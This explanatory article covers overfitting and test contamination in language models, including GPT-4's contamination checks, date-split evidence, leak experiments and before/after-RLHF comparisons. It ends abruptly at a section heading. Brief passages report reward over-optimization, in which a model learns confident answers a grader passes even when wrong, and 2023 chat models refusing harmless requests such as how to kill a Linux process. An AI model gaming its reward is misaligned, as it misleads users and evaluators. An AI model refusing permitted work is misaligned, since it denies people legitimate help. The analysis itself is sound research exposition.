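# Overfitting in large language models: how to detect it, and whether reinforcement learning damages general ability

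## What overfitting means for a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that its predictions match a huge body of example text. A model overfits when it matches the examples so closely that it does better on them, or on a test that resembles them, than on new cases of the same skill. The term comes from statistics, where the standard illustration is a curve that passes through every noisy data point but predicts new points poorly.

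The debate about overfitting in language models is mostly about benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers and buyers use to compare models. A high score may reflect skill, but it may also mean that the questions, or similar ones, were in the training text. People have suspected this of major releases since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. A separate concern is the training that comes after the initial training on text, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives numerical rewards for its attempts. This later training raises some scores, and people disagree about whether it lowers others.

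### The generalization gap

The basic measure of overfitting is the generalization gap, which is the score on material the model trained on minus the score on fresh material drawn in the same way. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 algebra problems picked at random from a set of 2,000. It then solves 920 of those and 740 of the other 1,000, so the scores are 92% and 74% and the gap is 18 points. Because the split was random, the two halves are about equally hard, and difficulty cannot explain the gap. Noise can explain a little of it, since the standard error on the 74% is about 1.4 points. With only 100 test problems, the standard error would be more than 4 points, so a five-point gap on a test that small may be due to chance.

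The gap between a model's scores on training problems and fresh ones measures how much the training score overstates its ability. A model with a large gap that scores 80% on fresh algebra problems is still better at algebra than a rival that scores 70% on the training problems and 69% on the fresh ones. Overfitting harms ability when further training raises the score on training problems but lowers the score on fresh ones.

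Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues ran a version of the algebra experiment on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They took Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, and trained it further on exact copies of half the tasks. Accuracy rose 17 points on that half and only 2 points, which is within the noise, on the other half. So about 15 points of the gain were specific to the tasks in the extra training. When they instead trained the model on reworded versions of the same tasks, accuracy rose 9 points on that half and 7 points on the other. The gap alone doesn't show whether the 7-point gain on the untrained half came from better programming or only from familiarity with the way MBPP poses its tasks.

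### A held-out test on the open web

The usual safeguard is to keep some questions out of training and test on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. It worked well while the same person controlled both the training set and the test set. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that evaluation designers used to specify both.

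Benchmark creators publish their test questions, and companies gather training text from much of the public web. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, filtered from a pool 10 to 20 times larger. With that much text, some of the test questions are probably included. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, define contamination as any overlap between the training set and the test set, and they regard it as unavoidable for now. Developers usually filter by searching for matching strings of text, which misses reworded questions. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed in Olmo 3's data.

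Outsiders mostly cannot check whether a model was trained on the test questions, because most developers keep their training data secret. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* examined 30 language models and found that 23 had published scores on public tests but no adequate account of the overlap. Outsiders therefore usually have to assume that a held-out test was kept out of the training data. Keeping the questions secret would not solve every problem. Hardt also relays critics' complaint that researchers who try to improve scores on the same benchmark for years end up building models around its quirks.

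Contamination can matter in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model is trained on its text corpus, even though the model is typically trained on each document only once or a few times. A famous riddle, a software licence or a popular exam question may appear on hundreds of sites, so the model is trained on it hundreds of times. Each repetition adjusts the parameters slightly towards that exact wording. Adjustments that many different texts share, such as those for grammar and common facts, accumulate, but later text tends to overwrite adjustments specific to one passage unless that passage keeps recurring.

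Such repetition is common. *Merlin* (2026), summarizing earlier work on cleaning up training text, gives exact-duplication rates of 6.7% for C4, a filtered crawl of the web, and 18.6% for RealNews, a collection of news articles. It also reports that removing exact copies cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold, and that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies. The link between repetition and memorization is the most widely corroborated result in the field, according to *FictionalQA* (2025), and larger models need fewer repeats. How fast memorization grows with repetition is less settled. Some of the work that *Merlin* summarizes finds that it grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that it grows faster than the number of copies, with rarely repeated text seldom memorized.

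Most of that evidence is observational, which leaves open whether a model knows a sentence because it was repeated or because it was easy to guess. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by training pairs of models that differed only in whether book passages, invented biographies and test questions had been added to their training text. They randomly assigned each item to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, which had 100 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion, so memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the text. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. When they came only in the last quarter, it retained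 more than when they were evenly spaced, which is consistent with later training overwriting what the model memorized earlier.

It is hard to say how this applies to the largest commercial models. Their corpora are far bigger, which dilutes the effect of any one passage. But the models are bigger too, and Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter models memorized passages from fewer copies than their 1-billion-parameter models did.

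### The stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The base model Llama 3.1 405B, given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences.

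All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on questions followed by good replies. The model learns to predict the replies token by token, the same way it learned to predict web pages.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from answers it has just written, which is called on-policy learning. The developers have the model write several answers to a prompt, for example eight, and each answer is scored. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If three of the eight are right, the average is 0.375, and in one simple variant each right answer gets a weight of +0.625 and each wrong one a weight of −0.375. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero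 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The updated model then writes the answers to the next prompt.

The two main forms of reinforcement learning for language models differ in how they score answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model's prediction is the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, such as by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the correct one or by running tests on code. RLVR needs tasks with a checkable result, while RLHF suits qualities, such as tone, that people recognize but cannot easily write down as a rule.

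A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and an optimizer with a free hand may wander a long way from the original model in pursuit of it. The standard recipe therefore charges for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

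Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training, and $r$ the reward. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. If an answer had probability 0.01 before and has 0.04 now, its term in the average is log 4, or about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty is 0.07, which is small if the answer's reward is 1. With $\beta$ at 1 the penalty exceeds the reward, so training gives little incentive to move the model that far.

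Plenty of current training omits this penalty, even though it may seem to be what protects a model's older abilities. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use no reference model. When training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and coworkers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set $\beta$ to zero.

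The order of the stages also varies. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the early pattern, went through SFT on about 10,000 examples, then reward modelling, then RLHF. DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that made RLVR popular, went through SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, a long run of RLVR, more SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finally reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3, use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then train one final model to match them on answers that the final model writes itself. So when a released model has lost an ability, its users can rarely tell which stage was responsible, and clear answers come from experiments that change one stage at a time.

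### Fitting the questions, the test or the reward

People use "overfitting" for at least three different failures, and a single score can't show which one has occurred. In an invented example, three models called Ash, Birch and Cedar all score 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions about household finance. The models write short answers, and a grader, also a language model, marks each one as pass or fail. The benchmark's owner then runs further checks.

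| Model | Published score | New questions by the same writers | Same skill, in letters from real customers | Original answers, re-marked by accountants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80% | 58% | 57% | 80% |
| Birch | 80% | 79% | 59% | 79% |
| Cedar | 80% | 80% | 78% | 56% |

Ash's pretraining text contained many of the 500 questions. It has overfitted to those particular questions, so its score drops when they change. Birch's training data didn't include the questions, but it did include thousands of exercises in the same style, where every figure in the question belongs in the sum. Birch does just as well on new questions from the same writers, but it makes mistakes on customer letters, which mention irrelevant figures. It has overfitted to a type of test. Cedar was trained by reinforcement learning against a grader much like the test's automatic grader, and it learned a confident, itemized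 style that the grader passes even when the total is wrong. It has overfitted to the reward signal. The automatic grader also passes these wrong answers on the customer letters, so detecting the problem requires a different grader.

The generalization gap detects the overfitting in Ash, at 22 points, but completely misses it in Birch and Cedar. The gap is measured using fresh draws of the same kind, which have the same test style and marking scheme, so it can't detect overfitting to either.

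Fitting a type of test is probably the most common of these failures, and the hardest to call a fault. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the lead shrank to about half a point on each. Memorized questions are an unlikely explanation, because on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the lead depended on the format. The newer models had no lead when each model was scored by which answer it found most probable as a continuation, but they did when the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice with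 lettered options. The newer models seem to have learned how to take a multiple-choice test. The researchers do not regard this as malpractice, and a model that can handle multiple choice has learned something, but its scores can't be fairly compared with those of a model that never had the practice.

Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar pattern by experiment. They trained Olmo 3 on half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Its score on TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles, did not change. That comparison is limited evidence because Olmo 3 was already scoring near chance on TrueDetective, where a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

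Researchers call overfitting to a reward over-optimization. The model does get better at what the reward measures, but, as Lambert puts it, "the metric itself was never quite right." Known cases include long, confident answers that score well but don't help the user, and the repetition of rare tokens that a reward model happens to score highly. A program that checks a final number is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which is one reason developers now feel able to drop the KL penalty in RLVR.

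### What "damage" could mean

To test whether reinforcement learning damages general ability, we can check whether the model, after a given stage of training, gets things wrong that it got right before. If it does, the ability may be gone, it may be harder to bring out, or the model may only have changed what it does by default.

A model might translate 70 out of 100 Welsh sentences correctly before reinforcement learning and only 50 afterwards. If the lost ability has been erased, no prompt will recover it, and teaching it again will take about as much data as teaching a similar model that never had it. If the ability is only harder to bring out, a few worked examples in the prompt or brief extra training on a small sample will return the score to about 70. If only a habit has changed, the model may be summarizing the sentences instead of translating them, and one line of instruction will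 fix the problem. There are no sharp boundaries between these cases, because the effort needed to recover an ability varies by degrees. Someone who types a plain request and reads the first reply can't tell them apart, but the difference matters to a developer deciding whether to retrain, and to anyone who wants to know what the model could do with better prompting or more training.

Lost abilities may often still be present in the model. According to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has, so it could plausibly make other abilities harder to draw out without deleting them. But the theory dates from a time when post-training used little compute. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, according to the online RLHF Book, and the share has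 been growing since. Longer runs have more opportunity to change what the model has stored.

Of the losses a model can show, a changed habit is the easiest to mistake for a more serious one. In 2023, some chat models refused harmless requests because of a single alarming word. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, meaning stop a program, and the model refuses, saying that harming processes is unethical. The refusal still recommends several tools for managing processes, including `kill`, the command the user needed, but a benchmark of Linux administration would probably have marked it as a failure. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, since the developers' choice of data and the system instructions also shaped such replies.

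## What the GPT-4 evidence shows

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but it is still a useful test case because people argued about both its test scores and the effects of its later training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, data or training method, but it does report how many test questions OpenAI found in the pretraining data, how GPT-4 scored on them, and how the base model compared with the finished one.

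### Searching for the test questions

OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits from the exam questions and the training text. It then picked three 50-character strings at random from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter than 50 characters. If any of these strings appeared in the training text, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then rescored each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the old and new scores.

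This check always catches a question that appears word for word in the training text, because every string in it will match. It can miss a partial copy, especially a short one. The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a newsletter article, points out that a long bar exam question may contain 1,500 different 50-character strings, and OpenAI tried only three. If a fifth of the strings are in the training text, the chance that all three tries miss is 0.8³, or about 51%. If half of them are, the chance is 12.5%.

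Rewording is a more serious problem. One changed character prevents a match for every string that includes it, so a copy in which every fiftieth character differs will never match. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the method brittle because it could miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed.

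The check can also count too many questions as contaminated. OpenAI compared only the question text, so a match doesn't mean that the answer was in the training data. A question that quotes a published text may match because of the quotation alone. That is probably why 82% of the multiple-choice questions in AP English Literature, an exam for US high-school students, counted as contaminated.

OpenAI did not check the RLHF data for test questions, reasoning that this dataset was vastly smaller than the pretraining data and unlikely to contain any particular question. That is plausible for most of the exams but less reassuring for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than the older GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF.

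### Scores on the matching questions

The results for five of the tests show how little pattern there is. The LSAT is the US law school admission test, the GRE is the equivalent for graduate school, MKSAP is a self-assessment for doctors, and HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems.

| Test | Questions | Share that matched | Score on matching questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
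| LSAT (multiple choice) | 100 | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| MKSAP | 1,080 | 19% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| AP English Literature (multiple choice) | 55 | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 25% | about 71% | 65.6% |

OpenAI did not publish the 71% for HumanEval, but it follows from the other figures. The overall score was 67.0% and the score on the clean three-quarters was 65.58%, so the score $x$ on the contaminated quarter must satisfy

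$$0.25x + 0.75 \times 65.58 = 67.0,$$

which gives $x \approx 71.3$. A gap of nearly 6 points looks like a sign of memorization. But only about 41 problems matched, and the standard error on the gap is about 8 points, so it could easily be chance.

OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on the exam results. It describes the "degradation" column in its table as the clean score minus the contaminated score, but the column actually shows the percentage change from the full score to the clean score. For the LSAT, the column shows 10%, although the clean and contaminated scores differ by 19.5 points. The percentage change is a reasonable measure for a narrower purpose, estimating how much the published score depends on the matching questions. Removing the matching questions changes the HumanEval score by 1.4 points, and would have raised GPT-4's scaled LSAT score from 163 to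 169.

The LSAT questions that matched GPT-4's training data were probably harder than the others, since training on them is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at them. The Kaitchup raises this possibility, which undermines the comparison in both directions, because a difference in difficulty can either hide a boost from memorization or look like one. GPT-4 might have scored 64% on the matching questions without having trained on them, or it might have scored 50% and gained the other 14 points from memorization. OpenAI's figures fit both explanations equally well. The Hubble experiments avoided this problem by choosing at random which questions went into the training text. For a finished model, the next best option is to measure difficulty by the share of human candidates who got each question right, but OpenAI did not publish such a comparison.

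Errors in the matching are another problem. If the "clean" group contains reworded copies, memorization raises both groups' scores and shrinks the difference between them.

MKSAP gives the most precise comparison, because 200 of its questions matched training data. GPT-4 scored 2.1 points lower on those than on the others, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Memorization is therefore unlikely to have raised its score on the matching questions by much more than 5 points, unless they happened to be harder. The tables are decent evidence against the claim that GPT-4's exam results came from word-for-word copies of the questions. They are weak evidence about reworded copies and almost no evidence about practice on similar questions.

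HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, provides better evidence in OpenAI's favour. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on a set of questions that the test's owners keep private, and 95.6% on a public set that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. This result doesn't depend on string matching. However, OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, had accidentally got into the training data, and dropped that benchmark from its results. The creators of BIG-bench had put a marker string in every file so that developers could filter the files out.

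Some of the overlap was intentional. OpenAI added problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two standard mathematics benchmarks, to the pretraining data to improve GPT-4's mathematics. These problems are separate from the test questions, and OpenAI estimated that only about 1% of the GSM8K test set was in the training data. Still, GPT-4 was trained on problems by the same writers in the same style. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K, against 57.1% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI advised readers to treat the result as something between true transfer and full training for the benchmark. A search for copied test questions can't detect this kind of overfitting, and researchers later wrote a new set of problems, GSM1k, partly to look for it.

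### The Codeforces date split

The best-known evidence that GPT-4 had memorized answers came from outside OpenAI. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 of the easiest pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website, and 0 out of 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021, so it may include problems published before then but mostly can't include later ones.

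The sample is small, but if GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve old and new problems, the chance that all ten successes would fall on the ten old ones would be only 1 in 184,756. However, the two groups may have been years apart, and the problems may have changed in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested GPT-4 on easy problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12.

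The two main alternatives to memorization are that new problems became harder, even among those Codeforces labels easy, and that their style drifted away from GPT-4's training data. Either change would normally be gradual, so neither would explain a sudden drop in GPT-4's performance within a week or so of its training cutoff. The narrower test is therefore more convincing than the original 10-to-0 result, although Narayanan and Kapoor gave no counts for it, and Codeforces publishes only a few easy problems in a week.

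They also found that GPT-4, given only the title of a problem, produced a link to the right contest. They took this as definitive proof that it had memorized problems. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorized something, but it could have remembered which contest a problem came from without remembering the solution.

The split didn't affect OpenAI's published Codeforces score, which came from recent contests. GPT-4's rating of 392 put it below the 5th percentile of competitors. The finding mattered because it cast doubt on GPT-4's scores on the other exams. Those exams were hard to divide by date, so nobody could repeat the experiment on them, as the AI Snake Oil article acknowledges.

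Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), ran the Codeforces experiment on a much larger scale, with 6,693 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They scored each program by the share of the problem's test cases it passed. GPT-4 averaged 37% on problems from before the cutoff and 16% on later ones. The average for GPT-3.5, which has the same cutoff, fell from 27% to 13%.

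They then checked whether GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often in its training data. As a rough measure of this, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test case rose by about 4.5% for each 2.7-fold increase in GitHub mentions, holding the difficulty rating fixed. They found no relationship for later problems.

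The problems from after the cutoff serve as a control. If popular problems tended to be easier than their ratings suggest, GPT-4 would also do better on popular problems from after the cutoff, but it didn't. The smaller number of later problems can't explain the difference either, because GPT-4's confidence intervals before and after the cutoff don't overlap. GPT-3.5's intervals do overlap, so the evidence is weaker for that model.

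The effect is modest, though. At 4.5% per step, the odds of passing would be about 35% higher for a problem with 1,000 GitHub mentions than for one with a single mention, which would raise a 37% pass rate to about 44%. GitHub mentions are a noisy measure of exposure in training, so the true effect of exposure may well be larger. But we can't attribute the whole fall from 37% to 16% to memorization on this evidence.

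Changes in difficulty may account for some of the fall. Roberts and colleagues found no significant difference in the mix of difficulty ratings before and after the cutoff. However, they seem to have run the test on proportions when it requires counts, which would make it almost unable to detect a difference. Multiplying their test statistic of 0.073 by the 1,378 later problems gives about 100, and anything above 7.8 would be significant at the usual 5% level. If they did use proportions, the mix of ratings changed. The GitHub result is more reliable because that analysis adjusts for difficulty.

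The published coefficients also suggest a less absolute break than 10 to 0. For the easiest problems, with minimal GitHub presence, they imply that GPT-4 passed about 71% of test cases on problems from before the cutoff and 47% on those from after it. For hard problems, rated 2,500, the estimate is about 13% in both periods. A flawed program can pass the simple test cases without solving the problem. Still, GPT-4 seems to have had some ability on new easy problems and much more success on old ones.

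Memorized answers are easier to spot on Project Euler, a site of math puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only the final number, without a program. It got some of the 765 older puzzles right and none of the 72 newer ones. Many of these puzzles need far more arithmetic than a model can do in a short reply, so a correct answer to one of the harder ones is hard to explain except by memory. The failures on the newer puzzles are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 might also have failed on equally hard older puzzles if their answers hadn't been online.

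Roberts and colleagues found no relationship, before or after the cutoff, between the number of copies of a problem on GitHub and GPT-4's ability to recall its title. If GPT-4 had learned about particular problems from those copies, we might have expected it to be better at recalling the titles of problems with more copies.

The cutoff date is also inexact. OpenAI states that a small amount of GPT-4's training data is more recent, and *Dated Data* (2024) cautions that the sources in a training set may not all stop at the reported date. Date splits therefore probably understate memorization, because some of the supposedly unseen problems were in the training data.

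The same pattern appears in a later model, GPT-4o. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested it on programming tasks from before and after its training cutoff. On the later tasks, the pass rate was 19 points lower in Java, at 32.8%, and 14 points lower in Scala, at 21.6%. It stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later tasks were simply harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, so the results favour contamination as the explanation. However, the OCaml and Haskell scores had less room to fall.

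### Before and after RLHF

OpenAI also tested whether RLHF had reduced GPT-4's abilities. It gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the base model and the RLHF model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability."

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. AP Calculus BC fell from 66.7% to 57.8% and AP Microeconomics from 90.0% to 76.7%, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. In all, 13 scores went up and 15 went down.

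The tests are too short for these changes to show that skills were lost or gained. The calculus section has 45 questions, so the fall of 8.9 points amounts to four questions, and its standard error is about 10 points. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, none of the 28 changes is more than twice its standard error. Comparing the two models' answers to each question would detect smaller changes, but OpenAI published only the totals.

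The average also gives every exam equal weight, so the 25 questions of the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, count as much as the 1,080 questions of MKSAP. The MKSAP score fell by 3.2 points, or about 35 questions, which is the closest result in the table to a detectable loss. Across all the exams, the finished model got about 8 fewer questions right out of roughly 3,340. Weighting every question equally therefore changes the average from a rise to a fall of 0.2 points, but OpenAI's conclusion about the average still holds.

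A model can forget a lot during RLHF even if its average score stays the same. Suppose the base model gets 737 questions right on a single 1,000-question exam and the finished model gets 740. RLHF may have added three correct answers and changed nothing else, or the model may have lost 100 correct answers and gained 103. At the extreme, it could have lost 260 and gained 263. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two models' answers question by question.

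OpenAI left out the free-response questions because the base model is bad at following instructions, which would have made the comparison unfair. The result therefore doesn't cover essays, long calculations or anything else that the model has to write out in full. The multiple-choice prompts also included worked examples with explanations, which help to bring out whatever ability a model has. This makes the comparison fairly good at detecting lost knowledge but poor at detecting changes in how the model responds to a plain request. The comparison also doesn't cover the changes that people noticed in GPT-4's answers between March and June 2023, which involved later versions.

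Contamination could also hide damage from RLHF. The models before and after RLHF share the same pretraining, so both may have memorized the same exam questions. If RLHF had weakened the model's reasoning but not its memory, the memorized questions would still have raised its score. The Kaitchup found that about 13% of the exam questions matched the training data, so contamination could hide a small loss but probably not a large one.

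OpenAI did find one clear decline after post-training, in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On part of the MMLU test, OpenAI grouped the probabilities each model gave to the options A to D into bands, then compared the probabilities in each band with the share of those answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each band. OpenAI reported that this error rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training, or from less than 1 percentage point to more than 7.

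A model can become less calibrated without getting more questions wrong. If it is right 75% of the time and its average confidence rises from 75% to 82%, its score stays the same, but its confidence becomes a worse guide to when to trust it. A developer can correct the probabilities with a simple formula if the answers the model is most confident about are still the ones most likely to be right, but rescaling can't recover the information lost if confidence no longer ranks the answers reliably.

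## How test questions in the training data change scores

The evidence on GPT-4 does not show how much leaked questions raised its scores. Nobody has published a controlled experiment on a model that large, but several teams have deliberately added test questions to the training data of smaller models. The effect on scores ranged from nothing to more than 50 points.

### Copies, model size and other text

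Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on educational web pages. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and removed near-duplicates, because a question seen in training could give away the answer to a similar one held out of it. They then kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted the rest at random points in the training text, between 4 and 144 times each.

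The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
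| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

When leaked questions appeared only four times in the training data, the 350-million-parameter model did better on them than the 1.6-billion-parameter model did on unseen questions. Based on the four-copy results, Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as 3 points to the 774-million-parameter model's score. One copy each of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of that model's training text.

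As in the Hubble experiments, leaked test questions had more effect on larger models and less effect when the training data contained more other text. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest's by 20. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount. Many commercial models train on well over ten times the Chinchilla amount, which suggests that a few leaked copies may not raise their scores much.

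Other experiments had found large effects from leaks, and *The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. It proposes that memorization depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its "incentive" (how much memorizing the test would reduce its total prediction error). The incentive depends on the "dose", the share of training tokens that come from the test. Twelve copies in 5 billion tokens are a dose 7.5 times higher than twelve copies in 37 billion, so memorizing them would reduce the model's total error much more. The table shows greater capacity counteracting dilution. From the smallest model to the largest, the dose from four copies falls about 13-fold because the larger models train on more text, yet the score gain rises from 6 points to 15.5.

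These experiments mostly used tests with a fixed set of possible answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) instead used MATH, a set of competition problems that require a written solution. The researchers pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing varying numbers of copies of the test. They also fitted a scaling law, a curve that predicts how error falls toward a minimum as computing increases. A single copy of the test lowered error below the minimum predicted for models trained without the test, even with unlimited computing. The improvement came from memorization and did not carry over to new problems. The minimum is extrapolated from very small models, though, so the result doesn't show how many points one copy would add to a large model's score.

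### How later training wears a leak away

The effect of leaked test questions on scores depends on when in training the leak happened. Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text and put all the leaked questions into the second of those 15 portions. After one more portion of clean text, the model still did better on the leaked questions. After five more, it had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. But when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage shrank and then levelled off above zero, so it seems to disappear completely only with new text.

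They also tried this on OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, starting from a partly trained version. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then continued training for 13% of the time remaining in the original run, and 87% of that gain disappeared. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, were still about 2 points too high.

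One reason for the fading is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The fraction of an update made at step $t_1$ that directly survives to step $t_2$ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the earlier update, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left. In their small model, forgetting was even faster than this formula implies. Applying the formula to published training settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These are rough estimates, because an early update also affects all the updates after it. Even if they are right, a test that leaked halfway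 through Llama 3's training had not faded by this route.

Test questions still get into the training data of recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA (a school science test) and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of the other two.

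The researchers then rescored the models, counting every reproduced question as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell by 16.6 points, from first place to last, and DeepSeek fell by 1.5. A model may be able to solve a question that it can also recite, so these drops don't measure how much the leak raised the scores. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited about four-fifths of the questions, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. This means it got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the others. If the others were equally hard and had not leaked, the leak would have added about 5 points to its score, far less than the 74-point drop. But a model that can recite that much of a test has probably trained on the rest too, which would raise both percentages. The true boost could therefore be much larger than 5 points, and measuring it would require a version of ERNIE trained without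 the test.

### What post-training does to a leak

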